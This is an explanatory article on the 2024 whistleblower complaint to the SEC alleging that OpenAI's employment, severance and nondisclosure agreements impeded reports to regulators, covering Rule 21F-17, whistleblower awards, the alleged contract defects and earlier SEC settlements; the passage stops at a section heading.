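# The 2024 whistleblower complaint to the SEC over OpenAI's employment agreements

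## What does SEC Rule 21F-17 forbid, and how does a complaint work?

In mid-2024 one or more anonymous insiders at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements unlawfully deterred staff from reporting to regulators. (A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to reveal specified information.) The complaint remains unpublished, but a follow-up letter dated 1 July 2024 from the whistleblowers' lawyers to Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, became public. The whistleblowers' legal claim rests on Rule 21F-17, a 2011 SEC regulation that forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation.

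### The SEC, securities and private companies

The SEC is the federal agency that enforces the laws on selling and trading investments. It can investigate, sue in federal court, bring its own administrative proceedings and obtain financial penalties, but the Department of Justice handles criminal prosecution. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion.

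The SEC's authority depends on a security being involved. Securities include stocks, bonds and investment contracts, which the Supreme Court defined in 1946 as arrangements where people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A stake in a business can therefore be a security even if no exchange lists it and nobody calls it a share.

A reporting company must file regular public reports with the SEC, including audited annual accounts, usually because its shares trade publicly. A private company has no publicly traded shares and files no such reports. It typically raises money from selected investors under exemptions from the duty to register an offering with the SEC. Those exemptions do not cover fraud, so a private company that deceives investors to sell them shares breaks the same antifraud law as a listed company would.

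In mid-2024, OpenAI was a private company. It had raised billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors through a for-profit subsidiary, and a nonprofit controlled the whole structure. Many employees also held a financial stake in the subsidiary.

### Section 21F of the Exchange Act

Rule 21F-17 takes its number from Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress added through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The section defines a whistleblower as an individual, or several acting jointly, who gives the SEC information about a securities law violation in the way the agency requires, so a company or an advocacy group cannot qualify.

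Congress requires the SEC to pay an award to whistleblowers who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case of sufficient size. SEC staff may not disclose anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, and no one can use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it. This protection does not apply when a defendant in a public proceeding is entitled to the material. The SEC may also share it with prosecutors and certain other regulators, who must keep it confidential.

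Section 21F also forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing a whistleblower for a lawful report. An employee who wins a retaliation suit gets the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The employee must sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when they knew or should have known the relevant facts, and in any case within ten years of the retaliation. This protection has gaps, notably for people who have complained only inside their company.

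None of these provisions mentions confidentiality agreements. The SEC addressed them in Rule 21F-17, using its power under Section 21F to make rules consistent with the section's purposes. The SEC (2011) adopted Rules 21F-1 to 21F-17 together, effective 12 August 2011. In the release explaining them, it reasoned that efforts to stop people from talking to its staff would conflict with the statute's aim of encouraging reports and would undercut the incentives Congress had just created.

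### The wording of Rule 21F-17(a)

The rule is titled *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The OpenAI complaint concerns paragraph (a), which is one sentence long.

The rule begins with "No person", and the Exchange Act uses "person" for companies as well as human beings. The rule does not limit the word to employers, listed companies or firms licensed by the SEC. In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, Bishop remarked that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone, in response to a settlement in which a broker-dealer and two investment advisers had impeded their own clients, not employees. Courts have addressed whether the rule applies as broadly as its wording suggests, and the question bears directly on a private company such as OpenAI.

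The rule's term for whom it protects, "an individual", is just as broad. The SEC changed its draft to make clear that the rule covers anyone who wants to report a possible violation, including people who do not use the formal whistleblower procedure. Victor Marrero, a federal judge in New York, accepted that reading in a case about an agreement with outside investors. According to a 2024 law-firm memorandum on Mondaq, he found nothing in the statute suggesting that Congress meant to protect only employees.

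The rule forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the SEC, including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The word "including" makes this an example rather than a limit, but it is less clear what else the rule covers. A company that sues a former employee for writing to the SEC has plainly acted to impede. A company that has its staff sign a restrictive contract, but never enforces it or threatens to, does not fit the example. The SEC has nonetheless treated the contract itself as a violation in a series of cases, and the complaint against OpenAI depends on that view.

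The rule's text gives the view some support because it omits "knowingly" and "wilfully", words that lawmakers use when they want to require proof of a state of mind. A company could argue that an action "to impede" must have impeding as its purpose, but the rule does not expressly require that intent. It also does not require the SEC to find an employee who wanted to report and kept quiet. The 2011 release supports the view too. In it, the SEC observed that an attempt to enforce a confidentiality agreement could inhibit reports even if no court would uphold the agreement. On this reasoning, a company cannot defend itself by showing that the clause was void all along, because an employee who reads it may not know that and may not want to pay a lawyer to find out.

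The individual must be free to communicate "directly" with the agency's staff, which suggests that a contract may not route reports through the company, for instance by requiring its consent first. Paragraph (b) of the rule authorises SEC staff to speak to a company's directors and employees without the consent of the company's lawyer, provided that the individual contacted the SEC first. Under the professional rules for American lawyers, a lawyer may not discuss a case with someone who has another lawyer in the matter unless that lawyer agrees or the law authorises the contact. Many SEC investigators are lawyers, and a company's directors and employees may count as represented by the company's counsel. Without paragraph (b), an investigator might have to ask the company's lawyer for permission to speak to a whistleblower, which would reveal the whistleblower to the company.

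Several business groups and a group of companies that included Google and Microsoft opposed paragraph (b) while the SEC was drafting it. They feared that investigators would use such conversations to obtain a company's confidential legal advice, and some argued that the SEC had no power to override the professional rules. The SEC answered that it was not overriding those rules, because they already make an exception for contacts that the law authorises. It added that its staff would keep following existing procedures for privileged material. The comments the SEC received on paragraph (a) were supportive.

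The rule protects communication with the SEC about a "possible securities law violation". The SEC first proposed the word "potential", and some commenters wanted "probable" or "likely". It chose "possible", which it also uses in its definition of a whistleblower, and explained that the information should have a "facially plausible relationship" to some violation. Frivolous submissions fail that test, and so do plainly stale ones. The violation can be small, and it can be one that is about to happen. It must concern federal securities law, so someone who reports only a breach of state or foreign law does not meet the definition of a whistleblower.

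The rule exempts agreements about information from the legal representation of a client, so a company may still hold its lawyers to their duty of confidence. The SEC also said it did not mean to stop professional or religious bodies from disciplining a member who breaks a recognised privilege, such as the one between psychiatrist and patient or priest and penitent.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC, because it refers to "Commission staff". The SEC stated in its 2011 release that the rule would not settle whether a confidentiality agreement is enforceable in other situations. An NDA does not breach the rule merely by barring an employee from talking to a newspaper.

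### From a tip to an order

By spring 2024, shortly before the OpenAI letter became public, the SEC had filed 23 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reports, according to its June letter to Senator Charles Grassley (SEC, 2024). Such a case can begin with Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral"). A whistleblower who wants an award must submit the form, online or on paper, and declare under penalty of perjury that its contents are true.

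A whistleblower can file anonymously but needs a lawyer to do so and remain eligible for an award. The whistleblower signs a paper form and gives it to the lawyer, who checks the client's identity, certifies that the submission is complete and accurate to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, and sends the information to the SEC without the name. If the SEC suspects deliberate falsehoods, it can demand the signed original, which the lawyer must hand over within seven days. Otherwise, the lawyer can withhold the name until the SEC is ready to pay an award.

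Every tip then goes to the Office of Market Intelligence, in the SEC's Division of Enforcement. In April 2024 its staff included 22 attorneys, three accountants and three market surveillance specialists. It processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2023. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a tip is more likely to reach investigators if it is specific, credible and timely, for example if it points to non-public documents. The office can assign a promising tip to a regional office or specialist unit, or pass it to staff who already have an investigation open. The SEC cannot act on matters outside the securities laws, though it may refer them to another authority. If a tip alleges interference with reporting, investigators consult the Office of the Whistleblower, which runs the programme.

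The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). About 27,000 of those were whistleblower tips, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), although two individuals submitted roughly 12,000 of them.

The staff conduct any investigation in private. The SEC generally will not comment on whether an investigation exists or how far it has got, a policy that it says protects both the inquiry and the people under scrutiny. Many investigations end without any public action, and Orrick put the number that closed this way in fiscal 2025 at 1,095. If a tip leads nowhere at first, the SEC keeps the information and may look at it again if more facts emerge, according to SEC guidance that Quinlivan quoted. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the SEC's silence whether the staff set a tip aside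 in the first week, are still investigating it, or closed the investigation long ago.

If a complaint leads to a public outcome, it is an enforcement action. The SEC may sue in court, but a company often agrees to a settled order without a trial. A settled order shows how the SEC interprets a rule, but courts do not have to follow that interpretation.

### What a whistleblower can earn

Whistleblowers can receive an award only if an SEC action results in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. Smaller actions can be combined to reach that threshold if they arise from the same core of facts. The SEC must then pay eligible whistleblowers a combined 10% to 30% of all the money it collects, not just the part above $1 million.

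In fiscal 2023 the SEC obtained a $10 million penalty in a case that concerned only Rule 21F-17, the largest such penalty at the time. If a company pays a penalty of that size in full, the whistleblower's award can range from $1 million (10%) to $3 million (30%). Because the maximum does not exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should receive the full 30%. A whistleblower can lose that presumption by taking part in the misconduct, delaying the report unreasonably, interfering with the company's internal reporting system or giving only limited help. If the SEC collects only $4 million, the range falls to between $400,000 and $1.2 million.

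Many tips about restrictive contracts could never qualify for an award under this formula. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, far below the threshold, in the SEC's first prominent case under Rule 21F-17.

Payment is also slow and uncertain. After a qualifying case, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and claimants have 90 days to apply. Staff issue a preliminary decision, which a claimant can contest before it becomes final. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. The following year it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*), compared with nearly $600 million in the record year of 2023. An employee who signs away the right to an award gives up a chance at a payment that, in a large case, can reach millions of dollars.

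## What did the OpenAI whistleblowers tell the SEC?

The whistleblowers sent their complaint to the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, with copies of OpenAI's agreements as exhibits. Their lawyers then sent Gensler a seven-page letter on 1 July 2024 (the July letter) that listed the alleged violations and urged the SEC to investigate at once. Outsiders know the complaint mainly through the July letter's description of it.

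### From the complaint to the newspapers

Stephen Kohn, of the Washington law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, represents the whistleblowers. According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, one or more of them contacted the firm about the legality of OpenAI's NDAs. The firm reviewed the agreements, concluded that they clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, and filed the complaint. It asked the SEC to investigate the NDAs and any "underlying issues or misconduct" that the agreements might have frightened employees out of reporting. Kohn did not describe any such misconduct.

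The exact filing date is not public. A mid-July Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, described the complaint as recently filed. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, dates it to July 2024, but the lawyers wrote on 1 July as if the SEC already had it.

The complaint's date matters for judging its effect. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI could take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. OpenAI then began to change its exit terms. The complaint may have come before or after those changes began, but the July letter came after, because in it the lawyers mentioned reforms "apparently being undertaken by the company".

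The lawyers marked the July letter strictly confidential, but it reached the press in less than two weeks. The whistleblowers gave a copy to the office of Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, according to his staff. The confidentiality duty in Section 21F did not prevent this because it binds the SEC, not the person who reports. The Washington Post broke the story on Saturday 13 July and published the letter. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release issued by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto the same day, says the Post obtained its copy from an unnamed congressional source. The source was probably Grassley's office, since it was giving copies to other news organisations by the following Monday. The firm also posted a redacted copy on its website.

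The leaked document was the letter, although the headline on the press release suggested otherwise. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reported that the Post had obtained the complaint as well. But the firm wrote that the details of the complaint had to remain confidential to protect the investigation, and neither the complaint nor its exhibits have been made public.

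The number of filers is also secret. Most headlines referred to "whistleblowers", but the lawyers wrote of "one or more" people and of their "client(s)", which could mean one person or a group filing jointly. Kohn also didn't specify whether his clients still worked at OpenAI, describing them as "one or more employees or former employees". A more precise description would have helped the company work out who had gone to the SEC.

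### The law firm's stake in the case

Kohn wrote that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto had opposed illegal NDAs since 1988 and had brought the SEC its first successful case over them, against KBR in 2015. In 2024 the firm won the first such case at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets and runs a similar whistleblower programme. According to a profile in The National Law Review, the firm's lawyers also worked with Congress on the whistleblower provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act and were leading contributors when the SEC wrote its 2011 rules. Those rules include Rule 21F-17, which the firm accused OpenAI of breaking.

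Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto also had a financial interest. *Our Firm's Hourly Fee Rates* explains that the firm represents most whistleblowers for a percentage of what they recover and charges nothing if they recover nothing. If it took the OpenAI case on those terms, it would earn a fee only if the SEC paid its clients an award, which could reach $3 million on a $10 million penalty.

Two days after the story broke, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked in *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs* (2024) that the easiest lucrative job in finance might be to join a hedge fund, sign its confidentiality agreement, circle the faulty sentence in red and mail it to the SEC. The SEC would then collect $10 million from the fund and pay the employee $3 million. An employee can in fact earn an award for reporting a badly drafted contract, even if that contract never silenced anyone.

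The firm looks for such contracts across the technology industry. According to Fortune (2023), the firm had already filed SEC complaints over NDAs at the video-game maker Electronic Arts, the payments company Block and an Apple subcontractor. Those contracts allegedly banned staff from sharing confidential information with any outsider and made no exception for regulators. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, which invites potential clients to get in touch, lists restrictive agreements first among the violations that AI employees might report.

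This history does not count against the allegations. The central question is what OpenAI's agreements contained, and the SEC can settle it by reading them. The lawyers called the NDAs "illegal" throughout the letter and the press release, but that was their conclusion as advocates, not a finding by the SEC or a court.

### The four alleged defects

The lawyers said OpenAI required employees to sign the restrictive contracts to get jobs, severance payments and other financial benefits. They referred to a "large number" of improper NDAs over a "long period of time", and listed four kinds of violation that their clients had documented. For each, they cited at least one earlier SEC order against another company.

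If an OpenAI employee believed the company had overstated its revenue to investors and wanted to tell the SEC, each of the four terms could discourage them in a different way.

The whistleblowers said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. A report that a company has deceived its investors criticizes the company, so an employee who takes such a clause literally will conclude that it forbids the report. Being right may not seem to protect the employee, because a promise not to disparage can cover true statements. The employee may also fear a heavy penalty for breaking the promise, especially after the reports that OpenAI could cancel earned equity.

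The lawyers alleged that employees needed OpenAI's permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An employee who asks for permission reveals that a report is coming and who is making it. The company can then refuse, delay or start looking for evidence against the employee. The requirement would also defeat the purpose of filing anonymously through a lawyer. It would apply to the most useful evidence, non-public documents, because companies usually regard them as confidential.

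The whistleblowers' lawyers told the SEC that OpenAI imposed confidentiality on agreements "that themselves contain securities violations". They reasoned that a contract that impedes reports to the SEC itself violates Rule 21F-17, so its text is evidence of the violation. A duty to keep that text secret therefore stops the employee from handing over the evidence. Read literally, such a term would have barred the whistleblowers from attaching their agreements to the complaint. Secrecy can also prevent colleagues from comparing contracts, so each may wrongly assume that the restriction is normal or that nobody else objects to it.

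**Award waivers.** The lawyers alleged that employees had to give up the payments that Congress created for whistleblowers. An award waiver removes a reason to speak but, unlike the other terms, does not forbid it. An employee who reports suspected fraud still risks their career, but can no longer expect compensation if the SEC wins. The waiver can also make it harder to find a lawyer, because one who works for a percentage of the award has little reason to represent a client who has waived it.

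The lawyers made another allegation beyond those on this list, that OpenAI required employees to notify the company of communications with government regulators, according to the trade publication *Compliance Week* (Nicodemus, 2024). Employees under such a requirement can report without permission, but it exposes them almost as surely as a clause requiring the company's consent. The SEC's $35 million settlement with the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023 involved a similar notice requirement for departing staff.

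Without the exhibits, an outsider cannot check these descriptions against the contracts. The exact wording could matter a great deal, because a contract with a restrictive clause might also have a savings clause stating that nothing in it limits reports to government agencies. One agreement might contain all four defects, or they might be spread over employment contracts, severance agreements and separate NDAs that different people signed at different times. The lawyers also referred repeatedly to OpenAI's "prior NDAs", and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reported that it was not immediately clear whether those agreements were still in effect.

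### What the lawyers asked the SEC to do

The first request was for the SEC commissioners to approve an investigation into the earlier NDAs immediately. The lawyers also wanted the agency to check whether OpenAI's changes were bringing it into full compliance with Rule 21F-17. They then asked for four specific measures:

- OpenAI should hand over every contract that contains an NDA.
- It should tell all current and former employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC.
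- It should pay a fine for each improper agreement.
- It should correct its past agreements and the "culture of secrecy" that they had created.

According to Law360, the lawyers demanded employment, severance and investor agreements, and any other agreement containing an NDA, which went well beyond the exhibits. A whistleblower can usually supply only the contracts that they or their colleagues signed, and may not know what the company asked executives or investors to sign. In including investor agreements, the lawyers also relied on the fact that the rule protects any individual, not only employees.

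If OpenAI only changes its template for new contracts, someone who left in 2022 may still believe that their old agreement forbids contact with the SEC. Notifying former staff would address this. Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, reported that the remedy should also cover harm that people had already suffered, such as the loss of severance pay.

The third request could have been expensive. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, the whistleblowers left the size of each fine to the SEC. If the agency counted each signed contract separately, the total would rise with the number of people who had signed. A larger total would strengthen the deterrent and make the sanctions more likely to pass $1 million, the point at which the whistleblowers, and perhaps their lawyers, could expect payment.

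Whistleblower Network News reported that the firm also made broader demands concerning AI companies in general. The firm called for an end to illegal NDAs, notice to staff that existing ones are void, and enforcement action against any company that had enforced such terms or retaliated against whistleblowers. It also wanted awards for people who report illegal NDAs.

### Why the lawyers wanted a penalty despite reforms

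By July 2024 OpenAI could say it was already fixing its contracts. The lawyers anticipated this defence and argued that the SEC should act anyway.

The lawyers relied first on the KBR case. The SEC had penalised KBR over a confidentiality statement that the company had drafted before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, even though KBR agreed to amend the wording and make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed it. The lawyers reasoned that if later correction did not protect KBR from a penalty, it should not protect OpenAI. The comparison supports their point that the SEC can punish a company that has reformed, but it does not show that the agency must, because the SEC chooses which cases to bring.

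The lawyers also argued that old agreements continue to affect people after a company stops using them. They described a "chilling effect" on people who had signed and a harmful message within the workplace, and insisted that OpenAI cure every improper NDA. This is a good reason to require notice to everyone who signed, but a weaker reason for a fine, since a company could notify them voluntarily.

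Their case for a fine depended more on its effect on other companies. The lawyers said that they wanted to send a message to the rest of the AI sector and the technology industry, not to attack OpenAI or hold back AI. Without a penalty, OpenAI's competitors would have little reason to check their own contracts, because they could expect to escape punishment by changing them after a newspaper exposed them.

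To show that Congress cared about this problem, the lawyers quoted a Senate Judiciary Committee report on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The committee condemned a "corporate code of silence" that allowed wrongdoing to continue. The quotation fits the lawyers' description of OpenAI, but the committee was particularly concerned with investors in publicly traded companies, and OpenAI was not publicly traded.

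### Other laws and the argument from AI risk

The lawyers relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, but they also cited a criminal statute, a presidential order and a law on trade secrets.

The criminal statute is 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added. It applies to anyone who knowingly harms a person, intending to retaliate for truthful information that person gave a law enforcement officer about a possible federal offence. Harm includes interfering with someone's job or livelihood, and the maximum prison sentence is ten years. The lawyers asked the SEC "to ensure that there have been no violations" of the statute, which is more cautious than an accusation. A restrictive contract alone would be hard to fit within the statute, because employees normally sign before they have reported anything that could prompt retaliation. The Department of Justice, rather than the SEC, would handle any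 prosecution.

Whistleblower Network News, summarising a fact sheet from the firm, instead cited a neighbouring provision, 18 U.S.C. 1514A, and called it an obstruction-of-justice law, but that section gives employees a civil claim against retaliation, mainly at publicly traded companies.

The presidential order was Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden issued in October 2023 to manage the risks of AI. The lawyers wrote that it "requires nothing less" than swift and aggressive enforcement of Rule 21F-17 in the AI sector. They reasoned that the order required the government to reduce AI's dangers and enforce existing laws, and that enforcement depends on insiders who feel free to speak. It is plausible that enforcement depends on such insiders, but the order did not support so strong a conclusion. The passage on enforcement that the lawyers quoted covers consumer protection, fraud, discrimination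 and privacy, and does not mention employment contracts. The order also excluded independent regulators such as the SEC from its definition of an agency and only encouraged them to use their powers. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this did not affect the claim under Rule 21F-17.

The firm's fact sheet also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade secret law. The immunity applies to any suspected violation of law, so in that respect it is broader than Rule 21F-17. The Act also requires employers to mention this immunity in contracts about confidential information, or to refer to a policy that does. The penalty for leaving it out is modest. If the employer later sues that employee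 under the Act, it cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees. An omission could weaken OpenAI's position in such a lawsuit, but it would not by itself expose the company to an SEC fine.

Alongside these legal claims, the lawyers warned about the dangers of AI. According to Law360, they cited a 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction" from AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed. They called restrictive NDAs "particularly egregious" given such dangers. These concerns may explain why the lawyers wanted the SEC to act quickly and why a senator and the press took an interest. They do not affect whether OpenAI broke the rule, because a clause that impedes reports to the SEC is equally unlawful at an engineering company such as KBR.

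### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said in a statement to the Washington Post, which Legal Dive reprinted, that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She added that OpenAI considered rigorous debate about the technology essential and had already changed its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms. The company did not respond to requests for comment from Reuters or from Business Insider, which published the letter in *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

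Wong's statement partly addressed one of the four alleged defects. Removing non-disparagement terms from the departure process helps people who leave afterwards, but it does not change a consent clause in a current employee's contract. Wong did not mention award waivers or secrecy about the agreements, and she did not say whether the earlier contracts contained the terms the lawyers described.

Her reference to the whistleblower policy also leaves open which document employees would follow if the policy allowed them to go to regulators but their contract required them to ask permission first. If the contract does not state that the policy takes priority, a cautious employee may well follow the contract, because the company could sue them for breaking it.

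## Which contract terms has the SEC treated as violations?

The whistleblowers' lawyers cited settled orders in which the SEC had found violations in severance agreements, employment contracts, an interview form, a compliance manual and releases that a bank's clients signed. The companies accepted the orders without admitting or denying the findings. The orders include close precedents for the allegations about OpenAI's consent clauses and award waivers, but a much weaker precedent for the non-disparagement allegation.

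### Clauses that require permission or notice

The SEC treated a confidentiality form used by KBR's internal investigators as a violation (*In the Matter of KBR, Inc*, 2015). Witnesses signed the form at the start of an interview, promising not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and could lose their jobs if they did. The form did not mention regulators, but its restriction was broad enough to cover talking to the SEC, and that was enough for a violation. KBR paid $130,000, agreed to contact past signers, and added a statement that employees could report to any government agency without the Law Department's approval and without telling the company.

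BlueLinx, a building-products distributor in Atlanta, used similar restrictions in its severance agreements. Some versions barred former employees from revealing confidential information without written consent. Others allowed disclosures required by law, but only if the employee notified the legal department first. A 2013 version required enough notice for BlueLinx to seek a court order limiting the disclosure. The exception did not cover voluntary tips to the SEC, because no law requires employees to send them. The SEC concluded that employees had to choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay (*In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc*, 2016).

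About 160 people signed the 2013 wording. BlueLinx paid $265,000 in four instalments and agreed to contact former employees who had signed any of the agreements since August 2011. It also had to put a "Protected Rights" clause in every employee agreement that restricted confidential information. The clause preserves the right to file complaints, hand over documents without notice and receive an award.

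From 2016 to 2020, the compliance manual of Guggenheim Securities, a New York broker-dealer, "strictly prohibited" employees from initiating contact with any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. Staff confirmed every year that they had read the manual and would follow it, and the firm repeated the instruction in its training slides. The SEC (2021) imposed a $208,912 penalty and a censure (a formal reprimand). By then, Guggenheim had replaced the passage and alerted its staff.

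The allegation that OpenAI employees needed permission to disclose confidential information to federal authorities closely matches these orders. An OpenAI agreement that expressly mentioned authorities would resemble Guggenheim's manual, and even a general ban without an exception would resemble KBR's form. The allegation that employees had to notify OpenAI of contacts with regulators matches the BlueLinx order. But the exhibits would have to show that the restriction applied to information an employee volunteered. A contract under which staff only had to pass on subpoenas would be harder to treat as a violation.

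### Award waivers

BlueLinx's 2013 agreements also contained an award waiver. Former employees could file a charge with the SEC or another agency only if the law required BlueLinx to let them, and they gave up "any monetary recovery" from it. The SEC objected that the waiver removed a financial incentive Congress had considered critical. It quoted a Senate committee's view that potential whistleblowers would weigh the minimum payout against the "enormous risk" of coming forward.

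Six days after the BlueLinx order, the SEC announced a settlement with Health Net, a Californian health insurer. In August 2011, after the SEC had adopted Rule 21F-17, Health Net added a waiver to its severance agreements that barred departing employees from applying for SEC awards, according to the SEC's *Company Punished for Severance Agreements That Removed Financial Incentives for Whistleblowing* (2016). Health Net deleted the reference to the SEC programme in June 2013 but kept a broader waiver of money from government proceedings until October 2015. The SEC objected to the broader waiver too, because it removed the same financial incentive for whistleblowing. The SEC found in its order that about 600 employees had signed the version in use until June 2013. Health Net paid $340,000 and agreed to tell former employees that they could seek awards.

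BlackRock, the asset manager, paid the same amount in January 2017. More than 1,000 departing employees had waived "any right to recovery of incentives for reporting of misconduct" to get their separation payments, according to the SEC's *BlackRock Charged With Removing Whistleblower Incentives in Separation Agreements* (2017). The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that, as the SEC noted, the agreement did not stop anyone from contacting the agency. Making employees give up the award was a violation by itself. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BlackRock Settles SEC Charges*, BlackRock had dropped the waiver before the SEC contacted it, and had also introduced yearly training on whistleblower rights. The SEC counted these steps in BlackRock's favour when it accepted the settlement, but still imposed a penalty.

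The allegation about OpenAI's waivers therefore has the strongest support in earlier orders. The exhibits would need to show only that employees gave up money from the government, even if the agreements did not restrict speech or mention the SEC. Severance agreements commonly release the employee's claims against the employer, but such a release does not necessarily cover an award from the SEC.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement without an exception for the SEC

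Brink's, which transports cash, required new US employees to promise not to share confidential information with any third party without an executive's written authorisation. Confidential information included financial information in internal records and ledgers, the sort of evidence a fraud report might contain. The contract made no exception for the SEC.

Two days after the KBR order, Brink's outside employment lawyers emailed the company a memo that recommended adding an exception for whistleblowers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), the company's legal team in Texas instead changed the contract a week later so that anyone who broke it would owe $75,000 plus Brink's legal costs. Lawyers at the Virginia headquarters added an exception to the severance template for managers in January 2017 and sent it to their Texas colleagues, who left the contract for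 rank-and-file staff unchanged until April 2019, more than a year after Brink's learned of the SEC's investigation.

Brink's paid $400,000. It agreed to add a protected-rights clause to its US employment agreements and to contact current and former employees who had signed the old contract.

The lawyers cited Brink's to support their allegation that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for the SEC. But the SEC's findings on Brink's concern confidentiality terms and do not mention a non-disparagement clause. A closer precedent is the telecommunications data company NeuStar, whose severance agreements barred former employees from disparaging it to a long list of people and bodies, among them regulators "including but not limited to the Securities and Exchange Commission". An employee who broke this promise forfeited all but $100 of their severance pay. The SEC's *In the Matter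 of NeuStar, Inc* (2016) found that at least 246 people had signed and imposed a $180,000 penalty. NeuStar rewrote the clause and agreed to notify former employees.

NeuStar's clause named the SEC, whereas the lawyers alleged only that OpenAI's clauses failed to make an exception for it. In *SEC Settles Two More Whistleblower Protection Cases* (2017), the law firm WilmerHale described the severance terms at both NeuStar and the energy company SandRidge as express bans on communicating with the government.

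The SEC could still combine the two precedents. In the Brink's order, it treated a general ban as covering the SEC unless the contract exempts it, and in the NeuStar order, it treated a non-disparagement clause as able to block a report to a regulator. OpenAI could answer that an ordinary reader takes "disparage" to mean public insults, not a factual report to a government agency. The exhibits would have to show how broadly OpenAI defined the word, because a ban on any negative statement to any third party would fit the orders much better than a ban on public criticism.

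### Secrecy about an agreement

From 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities typically asked clients to sign a release if they received a credit or settlement worth more than $1,000. The clients promised to keep the release and all information relating to their account secret. They could answer questions from the SEC, but the SEC (2024) found that the release barred them from contacting the agency on their own initiative. At least 362 clients signed, for credits or settlements of between about $1,000 and $165,000.

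In some cases J.P. Morgan had reported the underlying dispute to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC did not count this in the firm's favor, because the client still could not report. After SEC staff told the firm that the release broke the rule, it changed the wording and wrote to clients who had received the old version. It later accepted a censure and an $18 million penalty.

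The lawyers relied on this order for their allegation that OpenAI kept unlawful agreements confidential. However, the J.P. Morgan release covered more than its own text, because it also prevented clients from volunteering facts about a possible fraud on their account. If OpenAI's secrecy term covered only the contract, the allegation would depend on another clause being unlawful, since hiding an otherwise compliant contract would conceal little of interest to the SEC. The exhibits would therefore have to show what else the agreements contained.

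### Why the SEC did not need to find a silenced employee

The SEC said in the KBR order that it knew of no employee the form had stopped from contacting SEC staff, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the form. The agency still found that the language impeded reports, because employees faced discipline if they spoke without permission. It made similar statements about Guggenheim and BlackRock. The law firm Goodwin (2016) concluded from the Health Net case that such language alone was enough for a violation.

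Under this approach, to impede someone is to put an obstacle in their way, even if it doesn't stop them. When the SEC (2015) announced the KBR case, it referred to language with the "potential to stifle" whistleblowing. This reading is practical because an employee silenced by a contract will not contact the SEC, so if the agency had to find such a person, it could rarely act against the most effective clauses.

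WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* argued at the time that disciplining KBR appeared unwarranted on the facts and left companies unsure how to protect confidential and legally privileged information. The model clauses in later orders largely resolved the uncertainty about drafting, but the objection remains that KBR paid a penalty for an old form that, as far as anyone knew, had not stopped any employee from reporting misconduct.

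In two cases, the SEC found that the terms had affected someone. NeuStar's clause impeded at least one former employee, and an agreement at the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw initially discouraged another. Such evidence did not consistently lead to a larger penalty, since NeuStar paid less than BlackRock or Health Net. It could still help the OpenAI whistleblowers persuade the SEC that their case deserved attention.

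### When a savings clause helps

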